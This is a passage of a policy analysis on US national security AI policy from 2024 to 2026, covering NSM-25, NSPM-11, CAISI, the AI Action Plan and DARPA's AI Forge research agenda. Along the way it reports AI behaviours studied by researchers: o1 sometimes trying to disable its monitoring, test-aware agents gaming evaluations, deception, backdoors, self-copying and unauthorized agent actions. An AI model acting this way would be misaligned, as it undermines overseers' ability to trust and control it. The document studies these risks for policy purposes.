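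The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that frontier AI is "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". It adds that the Defense Department is not publicly known to use any frontier model in such a weapon. The dispute brings two parts of the assurance policy into conflict. Agencies must adopt only reliable systems, but a company that withholds a model from a use because it considers the model unreliable may be accused of preventing that use. The memorandum lets the government decide whether a system is reliable enough. That is defensible for decisions about war, but it gives officials a reason to discount warnings from the people who know the model best.

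### The two memoranda compared

| Subject | NSM-25 (2024) | NSPM-11 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models to test | Companies' leading models before release, whoever buys them | Systems for defense and intelligence use |
| Who is responsible | AISI, with classified tests by NSA, the Energy Department and others | Defense and intelligence agencies |
| Model behavior to test | Includes "system autonomy" | Not specified in the public text |
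| Research | Safety, possibly including interpretability; security and robustness | Reliability, robustness, steerability and controllability |
| New money | None | None |
| Limits on agencies' own use | Prohibited and high-impact lists with minimum practices | Bans on censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance; a governance policy due by 3 September 2026 |
| Humans in nuclear decisions | Agencies may not remove them | Not mentioned |
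| Autonomous weapons | Left to Directive 3000.09 | Directive 3000.09 to be updated |
| Exceptions | Waivers of safety practices, with yearly public totals | Waivers of contract termination, reported to the White House |
| Regular reports | Yearly reports to the president and inventories of high-impact uses | Yearly reviews of agency guidance |

The largest change is in testing. Under NSM-25, a civilian institute was to test companies' new models for dangerous abilities, including "system autonomy", even if the government never planned to use them. NSPM-11 drops the instruction to test for system autonomy and concerns whether a system is fit for a military or intelligence job. The new tests could therefore miss a model that no agency had bought but that could escape its developer's control and endanger people. CAISI could still test companies' models under its voluntary agreements, and Trump's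 Executive Order 14409, also of June 2026, dealt with tests of their cyber abilities.

The 2026 memorandum's research provisions are arguably more useful for preventing loss of control than those of the 2024 version. The 2024 version mentions interpretability only as a possible topic of safety research, while the 2026 version directs agencies to prioritize technologies that make AI steerable and controllable. Defense agencies have a practical reason to pay for that work because commanders need systems that follow orders. However, neither memorandum required a budget, and research on keeping a model obedient to commanders may not reveal whether it would deceive them.

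Oversight came to rely less on written lists of forbidden uses and more on the responsibility of commanders and agency heads. Homeland Security changed its rules in a similar way in September 2026, although nothing links that revision to NSPM-11. The department kept most of its prohibitions but let its chief AI officer waive them if the exception was consistent with law and government-wide policy. In FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology said that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule". Under the 2024 framework, officials could waive safety practices but not prohibitions.

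### The case for replacing NSM-25, and the objections

The administration argued that the old policy slowed adoption. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on NSPM-11 calls NSM-25 an outdated document that "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates" and left the military dependent on single vendors. In NSPM-11, Trump wrote that previous administrations had "imposed undue bureaucracy". Neither text gives an example of a project that NSM-25 delayed.

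The complaint about bureaucracy is plausible. Before using high-impact AI, an agency had to complete assessments, realistic tests and, where practicable, an independent evaluation, and then answer to a governance board and report its waivers. The complaint about vendors is weaker. NSM-25 told officials to seek rules that would give the government "access to a wide range of AI systems" and make it easier for small companies to compete. In May 2026, a month before Trump rescinded NSM-25, eight leading AI companies agreed to put their systems on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to the administration's own fact sheet. The memorandum had not prevented those agreements. Officials may have stopped enforcing it by then, but in that case it was no longer much of a burden.

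In *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, Giovanni Rocco of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomes the updated military policies and the expansion of technical talent, and presents the memorandum as modernizing defense and intelligence institutions. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a "decisive shift" from putting governance first to putting the speed of adoption first.

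The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, made the main criticism of what Trump removed. Its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) argues that NSPM-11 pays "lip service" to constitutional rights without telling agencies how to protect them, and does not replace the framework's list of prohibited uses, high-impact uses and minimum practices. EPIC also objects that the text refers to the civil liberties of "American citizens", when these protections extend to noncitizens in the United States.

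EPIC was right about the public text on the day of signing. But Trump had ordered a new governance policy for national security systems within 90 days, to resemble the rules for civilian agencies as far as appropriate. Those rules have their own high-impact category, so something like the framework's safeguards could return. EPIC's objections concerned what agencies might do to people with AI. Dropping the framework also removed requirements that would have helped against misalignment, such as testing and monitoring systems and considering how they might fail.

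Horowitz, at CFR, saw "more continuity than change" on the policies that affect national security agencies. Both memoranda hold human commanders responsible for the use of AI, and he said the update to the weapons directive was already expected. Small Wars Journal similarly emphasized the change in priorities more than the rules. Horowitz mainly doubted whether anyone would trust this White House to follow its own language on accountability. He also questioned what the country would gain by depriving itself of one of its leading AI companies.

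Nguyen was more favorable. He thought the administration was treating speed and safeguards as joint requirements, and he approved of building independent evaluation, standard tests and a dedicated test range inside the national security agencies. But he warned that a standard is only as useful as the means to verify it, and he wanted Congress to fund those means and write the main requirements into law.

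The Senate was already considering related rules in its annual defense bill. NOTUS reported in June 2026 that the bill would forbid the military from letting AI decide whether to use a nuclear weapon, and from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". The bill did not explain how much human judgment would be appropriate. It would also require the Pentagon to report to Congress incidents involving autonomous weapons.

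## The 2025 change of administration and the AI Action Plan

Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, Biden's order on AI, on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (Executive Order 14148, 2025) lists it among 78 Biden orders and memoranda to be cancelled. In the order's opening statement, Trump attacks Biden's policies on diversity, the border and climate, but gives no reason for revoking the AI order.

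Trump gave a reason three days later, when he signed Executive Order 14179, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which described the AI policies he was revoking as "barriers to American AI innovation". Six months later, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) said that Biden's order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". The plan's objection was to what the order might have led to, which makes sense because the order's main requirement for AI developers was to submit reports.

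### What ended and what survived

The revocation cancelled the order's two passages on AI that might escape human direction. One was a definition that mentioned evading human control, and the other let the Commerce Department make companies report tests for self-replication. *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, states that the reporting duty and the unfinished rules stopped that same day. After that, officials relied on what companies chose to tell them.

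The definition may have remained in federal policy until June 2026 through NSM-25, the 2024 national security memorandum, which had borrowed it. Lawyers could dispute whether a borrowed definition still applies once its source is no longer in effect. Executive Order 14148 had also told the national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend within 45 days which to rescind, but NSM-25 remained in effect after that review.

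Executive Order 14179 also made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and told three White House officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind, as the law allowed, whatever conflicted with the new policy. Because formal repeal can take months, agencies had to grant every available exemption in the meantime. The order does not mention safety or any risk from AI. It gave the same officials 180 days to write an action plan.

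*Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), explains how civil servants usually handle such a change. ARI expected staff to stop taking on new work, wind down anything the review found objectionable, and resume normal operations only once the new administration had approved a program. Trump had also frozen all unfinished regulations pending review. ARI thought completed documents, such as NIST's profile on generative AI, would probably survive.

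| Item | Legal basis | After 20 January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Company reports on large models and computing clusters | Order 14110, using the Defense Production Act | Ended at once |
| Rule to make those reports permanent | Proposed in September 2024 | Frozen, never finished |
| Rule on foreign customers of cloud companies | Proposed in January 2024 | Frozen pending review |
| AISI | The Commerce Department's existing powers | Continued, then became CAISI |
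| Budget office memos on agencies' own use of AI | Order 14110 | Replaced during 2025 |
| NSM-25 | A separate presidential memorandum | In force until June 2026 |
| NSF's pilot program giving researchers computing power | Order 14110 | Endorsed in the Action Plan |

AISI survived because the Commerce Department had created it under older powers. ARI and a technology trade association had also led more than 45 groups, including Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and Palantir, in asking Congress to make the institute permanent by law. In January, ARI predicted that the administration would at least rename it with a focus on innovation and American leadership, which is roughly what happened.

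The revocation affected work on loss of control less than the reaction to it suggested. No agency had a task specific to models that evade human control, and none had published a test for such evasion. The main loss was the government's power to demand information. That power mattered most for risks like this, because a company may be the only one that knows its model tried to copy itself.

### "AI safety" in the terms for NIST's partners

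The new priorities soon reached researchers outside government through the consortium that NIST had set up to support AISI. *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, EMEA Tribune's reprint of a WIRED story from early 2025, reports that NIST sent members a new agreement that no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills it expected of them. NIST instead asked members to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". It also dropped work on labeling synthetic content and tracing where content came from, and asked one group to develop testing tools "to expand America's global AI position".

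The story is probably accurate. The reporter quoted the new terms directly, and the phrase about human flourishing and economic competitiveness matches the policy statement in Executive Order 14179 almost word for word, as expected if the agency was applying that order. Stella Biderman, who runs the nonprofit research group Eleuther and worked with the institute, said on the record that the changes were "pretty much coming straight from the White House". In April, *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025), a comment piece for the news service MLex, also reported that the directive on ideological bias had begun to reach government scientists and their partners. The WIRED story does wrongly state that Biden's order created AISI.

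The effect of the new terms is harder to judge, and according to the story it is uncertain for most researchers' work. A member could still study deceptive models after NIST stopped asking for AI safety skills. The reporter recalled that the institute's remit under Biden had included finding out whether models could become deceptive, but the two test reports AISI published with its British counterpart describe no test of that. On deception, NIST was withdrawing a stated interest more than an established line of work. An anonymous researcher quoted in the story was worried mainly about unfair and discriminatory algorithms.

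NIST completed the change of vocabulary on 29 May 2026, when it renamed the AI Safety Institute Consortium the NIST AI Consortium. Its roughly 280 members had to sign an amendment to stay. FedScoop wrote that the announcement was the first news about the consortium in some time and that the group's activities had been unclear since it began.

The renamed consortium has six task groups. Five cover draft standards for testing whether a system meets its design requirements, the labeling of AI risks, evaluation methods, templates for documenting models, and chemical and biological security. The sixth works with IARPA on the errors and information leaks that make language models unreliable for intelligence analysis. No group focuses on deception or loss of control. The chemical and biological group, which deals with misuse, is the one NIST said it was restarting from the old consortium.

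### From AISI to CAISI

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned AISI into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Explaining the change in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and said, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards."

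Lutnick did not say which standards he meant. AISI never had the power to regulate, and its guidance for companies was still a draft when Biden left office, so nothing it had written was legally binding. He may have been thinking of Biden's AI policy in general. The rest of the statement is milder and presents CAISI as the industry's main point of contact for testing commercial systems.

The Commerce Department set out what CAISI should examine:

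- In evaluating AI capabilities that may threaten national security, it was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".
- In adversaries' AI systems, it was to look for security vulnerabilities and malign foreign influence, "including the possibility of backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior".
- It was also to compare American and adversary systems, track how widely people adopted foreign ones, and assess the state of international competition.

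"Demonstrable" set a standard of evidence similar to the one NIST used in 2024 to exclude "speculative" risks from its generative AI profile. The words "such as" allowed for other risks, and a result like Apollo Research's, in which OpenAI's o1 sometimes tried to disable its monitoring, could count as a demonstration. But the department did not mention autonomy, which NSM-25 had listed with the cyber, biological and chemical risks. NSM-25 was still in force, so for a year the institute had both a president's list and a shorter one from its own department.

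The item on backdoors is closer to the subject of how a model itself behaves. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that makes a model behave differently when it meets a certain input. Someone has to plant it, so it counts as an outside attack rather than misalignment. Tests for the two would overlap, however. The deceptive model in the *Sleeper Agents* experiment, for example, had a planted trigger. An evaluator who learned to find covert behavior in a Chinese model could try the same method on an American one, but the instruction covered only adversaries' systems.

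People who followed the institute disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie's post for ARI, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, included a statement welcoming "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025), in an opinion article that the Harvard Kennedy School excerpted, called the renaming "a mark of a deeper change in national priorities", away from long-term risk and public accountability and toward speed and competitiveness.

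There is evidence for both readings. CAISI kept the subjects on which AISI had published results, mainly hacking and biology, and still relied on voluntary agreements with companies to get access to models. Carvao's reading fits better with what AISI might have gone on to do. Under Biden, a misalignment researcher was the institute's head of AI safety, and the president had instructed it to test for autonomous behavior. After June 2025, a CAISI official who wanted to study loss of control had to argue that the risk was demonstrable and that it threatened national security.

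### What the Action Plan proposed on interpretability and control

The White House released the Action Plan on 23 July 2025, according to the *2025 AI Action Plan* entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, signed the introduction with David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Marco Rubio, then acting national security adviser. The plan's 30 sections cover subjects including data center permits, factory robots, export controls and deepfakes as evidence in court. One section, less than a page long, is called "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs".

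The AI Action Plan states that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and that technologists "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output". It argues that this can make a model's behavior hard to predict, which in turn can make the model hard to use in defense, national security or "other applications where lives are at stake". According to the plan, breakthroughs in interpretability, control and robustness would therefore help the United States use AI systems "to their fullest potential in high-stakes national security domains".

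Engineers can sometimes predict a model's behavior without being able to explain it. They might learn from thousands of trials that a model misreads one radar image in 500, and plan around that without knowing why it happens. A predictable model can also be misaligned. Once researchers had watched the coin-collecting agent go to the old spot a few times, they could easily predict that it would do so again. Explanation matters most where trials are a poor guide, such as when nobody has tested a situation or when a model acts differently under test. The White House did not mention either of these cases.

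The section has three recommended actions.

| Action | Agencies named |
|---|---|
| Launch a technology development program to advance interpretability, "AI control systems" and adversarial robustness | DARPA to lead, with CAISI and NSF |
| Make the three fields a priority in the next National AI R&D Strategic Plan | None here; another section makes the White House science office responsible for that plan |
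| Hold an AI hackathon in which academics test AI systems for "transparency, effectiveness, use control, and security vulnerabilities" | Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, CAISI and NSF, with academic partners |

The actions have no deadlines or funding amounts, and an action plan cannot provide funds, although the heading begins with "Invest". DARPA's program became AI Forge, which was announced in 2026.

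Two phrases in these actions are ambiguous. An "AI control system" could be a system for controlling AI, or an AI that controls something else, such as a power plant. The heading makes the first meaning much more likely, but the White House did not define the term, and DARPA's broad definition came only later, with AI Forge. "Use control" is an established term in nuclear weapons work for features that stop unauthorized people from setting off a bomb. If it has that meaning here, the hackathon was meant to test who can use an AI system, which concerns misuse, rather than whether the system follows instructions.

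The second action continued the series of research plans that began in 2016, none of which had made anyone responsible for long-term safety. The 2025 AI Action Plan partly avoided this weakness by naming an agency to lead a program.

### The model's own conduct in the rest of the plan

The plan's section on evaluations follows the one on interpretability and describes evaluations as the industry's way of judging the "performance and reliability" of its systems. NIST was to publish guidelines to help agencies run their own evaluations, and CAISI was to convene agencies and researchers at least twice a year to compare methods. The Energy Department and NSF were to build places to test AI in farming, transport and health care. The section does not address models that behave well only while being evaluated, a basic difficulty for any evaluation.

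The section on national security risks in frontier models is mostly about what people might do with them. It warns of cyberattacks, of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, and of "novel security vulnerabilities". CAISI was to lead evaluations of such risks with the companies that build the models. The White House argued for starting with American models because America leads in AI, so the risks in its models are "likely to be a preview" of what foreign adversaries will soon have. It applied this argument only to what adversaries might do with such models, but the argument would also hold for misalignment, since researchers would expect new kinds of unintended behavior to appear first in the most capable models.

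CAISI was also to examine adversaries' AI for "the possibility of backdoors and other malicious behavior", which is the closest the plan comes to discussing conduct by the model itself. The wording nearly repeats the June statement on CAISI but omits the word "covert". That was probably just an edit, and a backdoor is covert by nature, but as a result the plan never mentions concealment by an AI system.

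In the plan's introduction, Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio wrote more broadly that the government must prevent theft and misuse of the technology "as well as monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks from AI". Misalignment would fit among these other risks, but so would mass unemployment or a stock market crash. None of the plan's actions refers back to the phrase about unforeseen risks.

Several sections of the plan cover malfunctions and attacks. One calls for NIST, CISA and others to prepare for AI incidents, to limit damage to essential services "if systems fail". Another calls for AI in safety-critical work to be able to detect shifts in its own performance and signs of tampering. CAISI and the security agencies were to help companies protect their models from hackers and insiders. Like AISI's earlier advice on theft, that help could also hinder a model that tried to copy itself.

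The plan also calls for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its 2023 risk framework. It does not call for changes to the framework's advice on shutting down systems that depart from their intended use or halting development when risks are catastrophic.

The AI Action Plan uses the word "safety" only in "safety-critical". It applies "alignment", researchers' term for getting a model to pursue the right goals, to models only once, where CAISI is asked to study Chinese models "for alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points".

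### Whether this was loss-of-control policy under another name

Some readers could take the passage on interpretability as loss-of-control policy that avoids the term, and its subject matter supports that reading. Interpretability research could reveal that a model's real reasons differ from the ones it gives. AI control, in the sense safety researchers use, is meant to limit the harm such a model could do. An official who wanted the government to prepare for loss of control in 2025 and could choose only three research fields might well have chosen the three in this passage.

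The politics of the time also make the reading plausible. Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris in February that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". NIST had apparently removed "AI safety" from its partners' terms, and Lutnick had taken "safety" out of the institute's name. An official who thought this research was urgent had good reason to present it as a way for the military to use AI with confidence. But this is only evidence of a motive, and nobody who worked on the passage has publicly said that it was theirs.

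The text itself suggests otherwise. It says unpredictable systems are hard to use and gives more use as the benefit. The White House did not mention deception, evasion of oversight, self-copying or resistance to shutdown. The language was already available to officials in government documents. Biden's order had referred to "deception or obfuscation", NTIA had written about AI systems escaping human control, and NSF's 2023 research call had described systems "competently achieving unintended objectives". Adversarial robustness, the third field, is about withstanding attackers. *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary by the Georgetown University research center CSET, likewise describes the passage as a response to the difficulty of using unpredictable AI in national security.

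The two aims would lead to much of the same research. For example, a model might identify military vehicles in drone footage partly by detecting muddy ground, because its training pictures of tanks were taken in wet weather. Interpretability tools could find this error, and both a reliability program and a loss-of-control program would fund them. The programs would differ over a model that gets perfect test scores because it can detect when it is being tested. A program that judges success by test scores would approve that model, while one concerned with loss of control would also examine how it behaves when it does not detect a test.

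Other parts of the plan suggest that it was not written with the second model in mind. The plan told the Defense Department to list tasks that AI should take over and, once one had been automated successfully, to "permanently transition" it to AI "as quickly as practicable". It did not require the department to wait until researchers could explain the models involved. A plan mainly concerned with loss of control would probably have made some of that handover depend on the research. The administration moved toward that concern a year later, when NSPM-11 required defense and intelligence agencies to adopt controllable systems.

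This passage of the AI Action Plan supports research that is useful to people worried about loss of control, but it didn't require anyone to study loss of control itself. Biden's order mentioned the danger in a definition but gave no agency work specific to it. The Action Plan passage didn't mention the danger, but it probably did more for research because it gave relevant work to named agencies. However, DARPA could have met its terms entirely with projects on problems such as AI systems mislabeling tanks, so the passage's value for research on loss of control depended on which projects the agency chose.

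### Where the wording came from, and how people received it

The White House invited public comments before writing the plan and received more than 10,000, according to Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration’s AI Action Plan*. The White House did not say which ones it used. The plan's footnotes cite laws, executive orders, a speech by Vance and agency publications, but no public comment. Any claim that the passage came from a particular submission is therefore based on similarities between the two texts.

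The plan's section on interpretability seems closest to earlier proposals from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). FAS had argued that the government should prefer interpretable AI when it buys systems, especially for high-stakes uses, and should make research agreements with AI companies and interpretability groups to test critical systems. After the plan came out, FAS wrote that the administration had taken up "forward-looking proposals" that echoed earlier ones. ARI is a less likely source. In the national security part of its March comment, ARI (2025) warned that terrorists could use AI to design cyberattacks or pathogens and that hostile governments would try to steal American models. Those concerns match the plan's section on national security risks much better than its section on interpretability.

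Officials may not have needed outside help to choose interpretability and robustness as research priorities. NSM-25 had already directed agencies to prioritize research on robustness and on AI safety, with interpretability as a possible safety topic. NSF had funded work on how trained models work internally since 2023, and DARPA had run a program on explaining AI decisions years before that. Only "control" was new as a named field for federal research. The term may have come from a public comment, from the safety researchers who coined its narrow meaning, or from a military official who meant only that weapons should obey orders.

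ARI praised the passage most warmly. Its *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan* places "a call for major investment in AI interpretability, control, and robustness" at the heart of the plan and counts it among the policies that increase oversight and reduce risk. That is generous, since the passage is one of 30 sections and has three actions and no budget. ARI was right, though, that this part of the plan had bipartisan support, and it contrasted such provisions with more divisive ones, such as withholding money from states with strict AI laws.

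FAS called the research agenda "ambitious and far-reaching". In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, written for the Institute for Law & AI on the day the plan was released, Bullock (2025) listed the section on national security evaluations first. He added that the plan's value would depend on how executive orders and agencies carried it out. This caution applies especially to the interpretability passage, which says very little about what the DARPA program should study.

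Insurance Journal's *‘AI Action Plan’ Does Not Address AGI, Superintelligence, or Alternate Intelligence* (2025), an opinion piece in a trade magazine, quotes the passage and accepts that it identifies part of the "Black Box problem", the difficulty of seeing why a system does what it does. But it complains that the plan ignores how much worse this problem would become with AGI or more advanced systems. Biden's order did not mention AGI either, but the complaint has more force against the Action Plan, which admits that nobody fully understands current models and still describes the consequence only as a difficulty in using them.

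The FAS proposal on buying AI would have put more direct pressure on companies than the other one. If agencies had to prefer models whose behavior someone could explain, developers would have had a commercial reason to do the research themselves. The Action Plan instead includes a condition that companies wanting to sell large language models to the government make systems that are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias".

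## What followed from the Action Plan: AI Forge and the other tasks

The Action Plan's passage on interpretability, control and robustness set agencies three tasks. One was to launch a technology program led by DARPA, which became AI Forge. By late 2026, AI Forge had a research agenda, interest from nearly 130 universities and a stated funding amount, but no research awards had been announced. The other two tasks produced much less.

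| Action in the plan | What followed | Money | Visible result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A DARPA-led program on the three fields | AI Forge, launched in June 2026 | $40 million, with no stated payer or period | Two research agendas, no announced award |
| Priority in the next national AI research plan | A request for comments that predates the Action Plan | None | No sign of a new plan by January 2026 |
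| A hackathon to test AI systems | No mention in a House committee's January 2026 summary | None stated | None |

### From one sentence to a research forum

DARPA began with a workshop in January 2026, where eight leading AI companies, the chief AI officers of more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies, and other officials agreed on a list of unsolved problems. DARPA also talked to the people who wrote the Action Plan. On 1 June it published the resulting 16-page agenda of 15 research challenges, which it promised to revise every six months.

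On the same day, DARPA asked American universities what they could contribute. Its *AI Forge Program* (2026) allowed each university one response of up to eight pages, due by 22 June. DARPA planned to fund "Project Ventures", university-led projects that would last up to a year and cost from $750,000 to $3 million "or higher", and expected to make several awards a year. It received nearly 130 responses and took them as confirmation of an "urgent, nationwide demand". The number is weaker evidence of demand than DARPA suggested, because responding committed a university to nothing and most research offices pursue new sources of federal money.

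DARPA leads the program, NSF co-leads it, and CAISI works closely with both. *Frontier AI for National Security*, a slide presentation by DARPA's program manager (Marge, 2026), describes the program's structure. A governing council of the two lead agencies manages the program, provides "base funding" and approves projects. AI companies form a scientific advisory board and supply computing power and credits for using their models. A separate national security board contributes data and military problems. Riverside Research, a nonprofit, administers the forum.

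GovSignals' *About AI Forge* describes the application process. In each cycle, a university may submit one abstract on one challenge, and the council invites some teams to present their ideas in person or online. The winners negotiate a subcontract with Riverside Research, have 12 months to do the work, and then demonstrate their results to the council.

Under these rules, a university with strong groups in both interpretability and deceptive models has to choose between them. Independent organizations, including Apollo Research and the Alignment Research Center, did much of the early testing for deception and self-replication. Such organizations cannot lead a project, but universities may bring in outside partners if Riverside Research approves. Project leaders must be US citizens or permanent residents, and other foreign researchers need approval to take part.

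Access to models may be a bigger problem. The first cycle offers cloud computing and credits for using companies' models. Credits normally let a researcher send questions to a model and read its answers, but not examine its internal workings. Unless companies grant more access, teams studying how a model reaches its decisions will have to use open-weight models, which may differ from the ones the military plans to buy.

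### Three thrusts and 15 challenges

DARPA divided its agenda into three "thrusts" of five challenges each, one for each field in the Action Plan.

In the interpretability thrust, DARPA seeks tools that people could use in the field. Many existing tools find only correlations. They might show, for example, that a part of a model associated with muddy ground was active when the model labeled a photograph as a tank. DARPA wants evidence of causes, such as whether the label would change if that part were inactive. Other challenges include tracing a failure that appears only after many steps, explaining why an agent chose a whole sequence of actions, and judging the scientific work of systems that know more than their judges. DARPA also wants to automate explanation, because experts cannot study every model by hand, but it warns that automation could produce "fluent but unfaithful narratives"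 that people trust too much.

Under the control thrust, researchers are to make models steerable from within, record where each component came from, confine agents in secure sandboxes, correct agents while they work, and design evaluations that predict behavior after deployment.

The challenge on components, which DARPA calls provenance, covers AI systems that write code, create training data or adjust other models. DARPA is concerned that misalignment in one component could spread to others, and wants officials to be able to identify which parts of a system AI wrote. In 2024, NSM-25 directed AISI to test whether models could automate building other dangerous models. The problem that concerns DARPA is less dramatic and probably more common, since it includes flaws that pass unnoticed from one model to another.

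All five challenges in the robustness thrust concern attackers. They cover poisoned training data, opponents who use AI to search for weaknesses, groups of agents that an enemy has infiltrated, systems that keep learning while in use, and ways to measure resistance to attack. In the challenge on continued learning, DARPA says the benefits outweigh the risks and discusses only the risk that an enemy will corrupt the data. Such a system can also change for the worse without an enemy, if its daily experience rewards the wrong behavior. The 2016 research plan raised a similar concern when it called for values that would survive self-modification.

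Five kinds of trouble in the agenda come from a model's own conduct. They all appear in the control thrust.

| Problem | Meaning | What DARPA wants |
|---|---|---|
| Goal misspecification | The training objective does not capture what people wanted | Models that ask for guidance when the stakes are high |
| Goal misgeneralization | An ability that worked in training fails badly in a new situation | Predictable behavior when the task or setting changes |
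| Internal misalignment | An agent's learned goals differ from its operator's intent | Enforceable limits on agents that nobody has to trust |
| Test awareness | An agent learns that it is in a test and games the result | Evaluations that predict real behavior |
| Deception and goal drift | An agent misleads people, or its aims shift over time | Red-team exercises that look for both |

The first two problems call for different remedies. Suppose the military trains an agent to schedule repairs and rewards it for closing requests quickly. The agent might learn to close difficult requests without fixing anything. This is misspecification, and a better reward could solve it. If the reward was right but every base in the training data had a full stock of parts, the agent might behave absurdly at a base that had run out. This is misgeneralization, and rewriting the reward would not help. An agent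 that detected the unfamiliar situation and referred it to a person would do better.

Test awareness undermines the evidence officials use to judge the other problems. An agent that had learned to recognize tests might stay within its spending limit in all 500 trials but ignore the limit when given a real budget.

### How the wording changed

The Action Plan does not mention that a model might pursue a goal of its own or deceive its testers. DARPA's agenda mentions both possibilities, and also that an AI scientist might show "rogue behavior".

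The workshop probably explains much of the difference. Researchers at the companies that took part routinely use terms like misgeneralization and test awareness, and a technical agenda needs more precise language than a White House strategy. The stronger wording therefore doesn't prove that DARPA was more worried than the White House. DARPA consulted the plan's authors but didn't report what they said, so the consultation doesn't show whether they had these dangers in mind all along.

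Congressional staff had already interpreted the plan's term "AI control" in a sense close to preventing loss of control. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing paper for a January hearing with Michael Kratsios, explained it as "ensuring AI systems remain in human control". A model that followed instructions but that nobody could stop would meet DARPA's definition but not the committee's.

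DARPA's agenda does not use the phrase "loss of control" or mention self-replication, but its sandbox challenge would help contain a model that tried to copy itself, and its challenge on correcting agents includes pausing them. DARPA came closest to mentioning loss of control in its launch announcement, which described the control research as groundwork for "maintaining meaningful human control over future, more capable AI systems".

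### The second agenda

By 25 November 2026 GovSignals had posted an agenda for a second cycle. It has nine challenges, down from 15, and adds a fourth thrust on AI assurance, meaning evidence that justifies trusting a system for a particular job. The challenge of judging AI-generated science has moved to this thrust from interpretability. Another assurance challenge is to keep the evidence valid as conditions change. Developers update models often, so a test of last month's version may no longer apply.

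The most significant addition is a control challenge, "Control Autonomous R&D and Experimentation". In the first agenda, automated scientists were one example of a use for sandboxes. Marge's August slides suggest one reason for the interest. They list recent models and label two from February 2026, Anthropic's Claude 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, "recursive self-improvement". Neither model met the 2016 task force's definition of that phrase, but the label shows that the person running AI Forge regarded the subject as current.

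The second agenda also came after the companies disclosed that their agents had taken unauthorized actions during training and testing. Its emphasis on enforcing authorized limits would suit such cases, but GovSignals gives no reason for the changes, and DARPA had already planned a revision for around that time.

### Whose $40 million?

In October 2026, the Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, gave a total for the program. The press release on a new agreement between the department and NSF lists "AI Forge ($40 million)" among their areas of joint interest. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, a Caribbean news site, reprinted the release.

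The release gives the AI Forge figure only in parentheses, without stating whose money it is or how many years it covers. In the same paragraph, it states that the department is "dedicating $200M" to the Programmable Cloud Labs, a network of remotely operated laboratories, starting in the 2028 budget year. The AI Forge agreement provides a framework for cooperation that depends on each agency's "available resources", so it probably does not commit either agency to a sum.

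Marge's diagram suggests that DARPA and NSF share the base funding, since both sit on the council that provides it. The word "base" implies that others may also contribute. GovSignals lists IARPA, Cyber Command and the Army, Navy and Air Force among the program's government sponsors, although some may supply only problems and data.

The number of projects that $40 million could buy depends on their size.

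| Cost of each project | Projects for $40 million |
|---|---|
| $750,000, the bottom of DARPA's stated range | 53 |
| $1.5 million, the cap in the first cycle | 26 |
| $3 million, the top figure DARPA named | 13 |

These are upper limits, because Riverside Research's administrative costs may come out of the same sum. Teams leave hardware and cloud costs out of their main budgets, so computing could also reduce the number of projects if companies do not donate enough of it. At the first-cycle cap, the money would pay for fewer than two projects on each of the original 15 challenges. If "several" awards a year meant eight, the money would last a little over three years.

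The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes an effort to use AI in scientific research. The announced sum is more than 125 times the AI Forge figure, though the comparison is rough because Genesis is a national program involving several agencies and AI Forge pays mainly for academic staff. But many of the Genesis systems would be AI agents doing science, and through AI Forge the government has asked researchers to work out how to check and contain such agents.

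### No announced awards

On 26 August 2026, GovSignals' page about the forum listed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published outcomes. A day later, GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum* described the first cycle as closed. As of 25 November, the program's portal still listed no winner and had a notice that the next schedule would appear on 23 October.

Riverside Research may have signed subcontracts without announcing them. In its June request, DARPA asked universities whether they could complete such a contract within 30 days of being selected, so it evidently knew this stage could cause delay. Even a project that started in December 2026 would have until December 2027 to demonstrate its results, more than two years after the Action Plan.

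Marge contrasted AI Forge's "6-month venture cycles" with rigid government procurement that takes years. The six months probably refers to the interval between calls for proposals, since each project lasts a year. That is fast for government, but developers may release several successors to a model while a university team is studying it. Research on general methods, such as how to detect test awareness, should stay useful longer than findings about one model's faults.

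### How AI Forge compares with earlier programs

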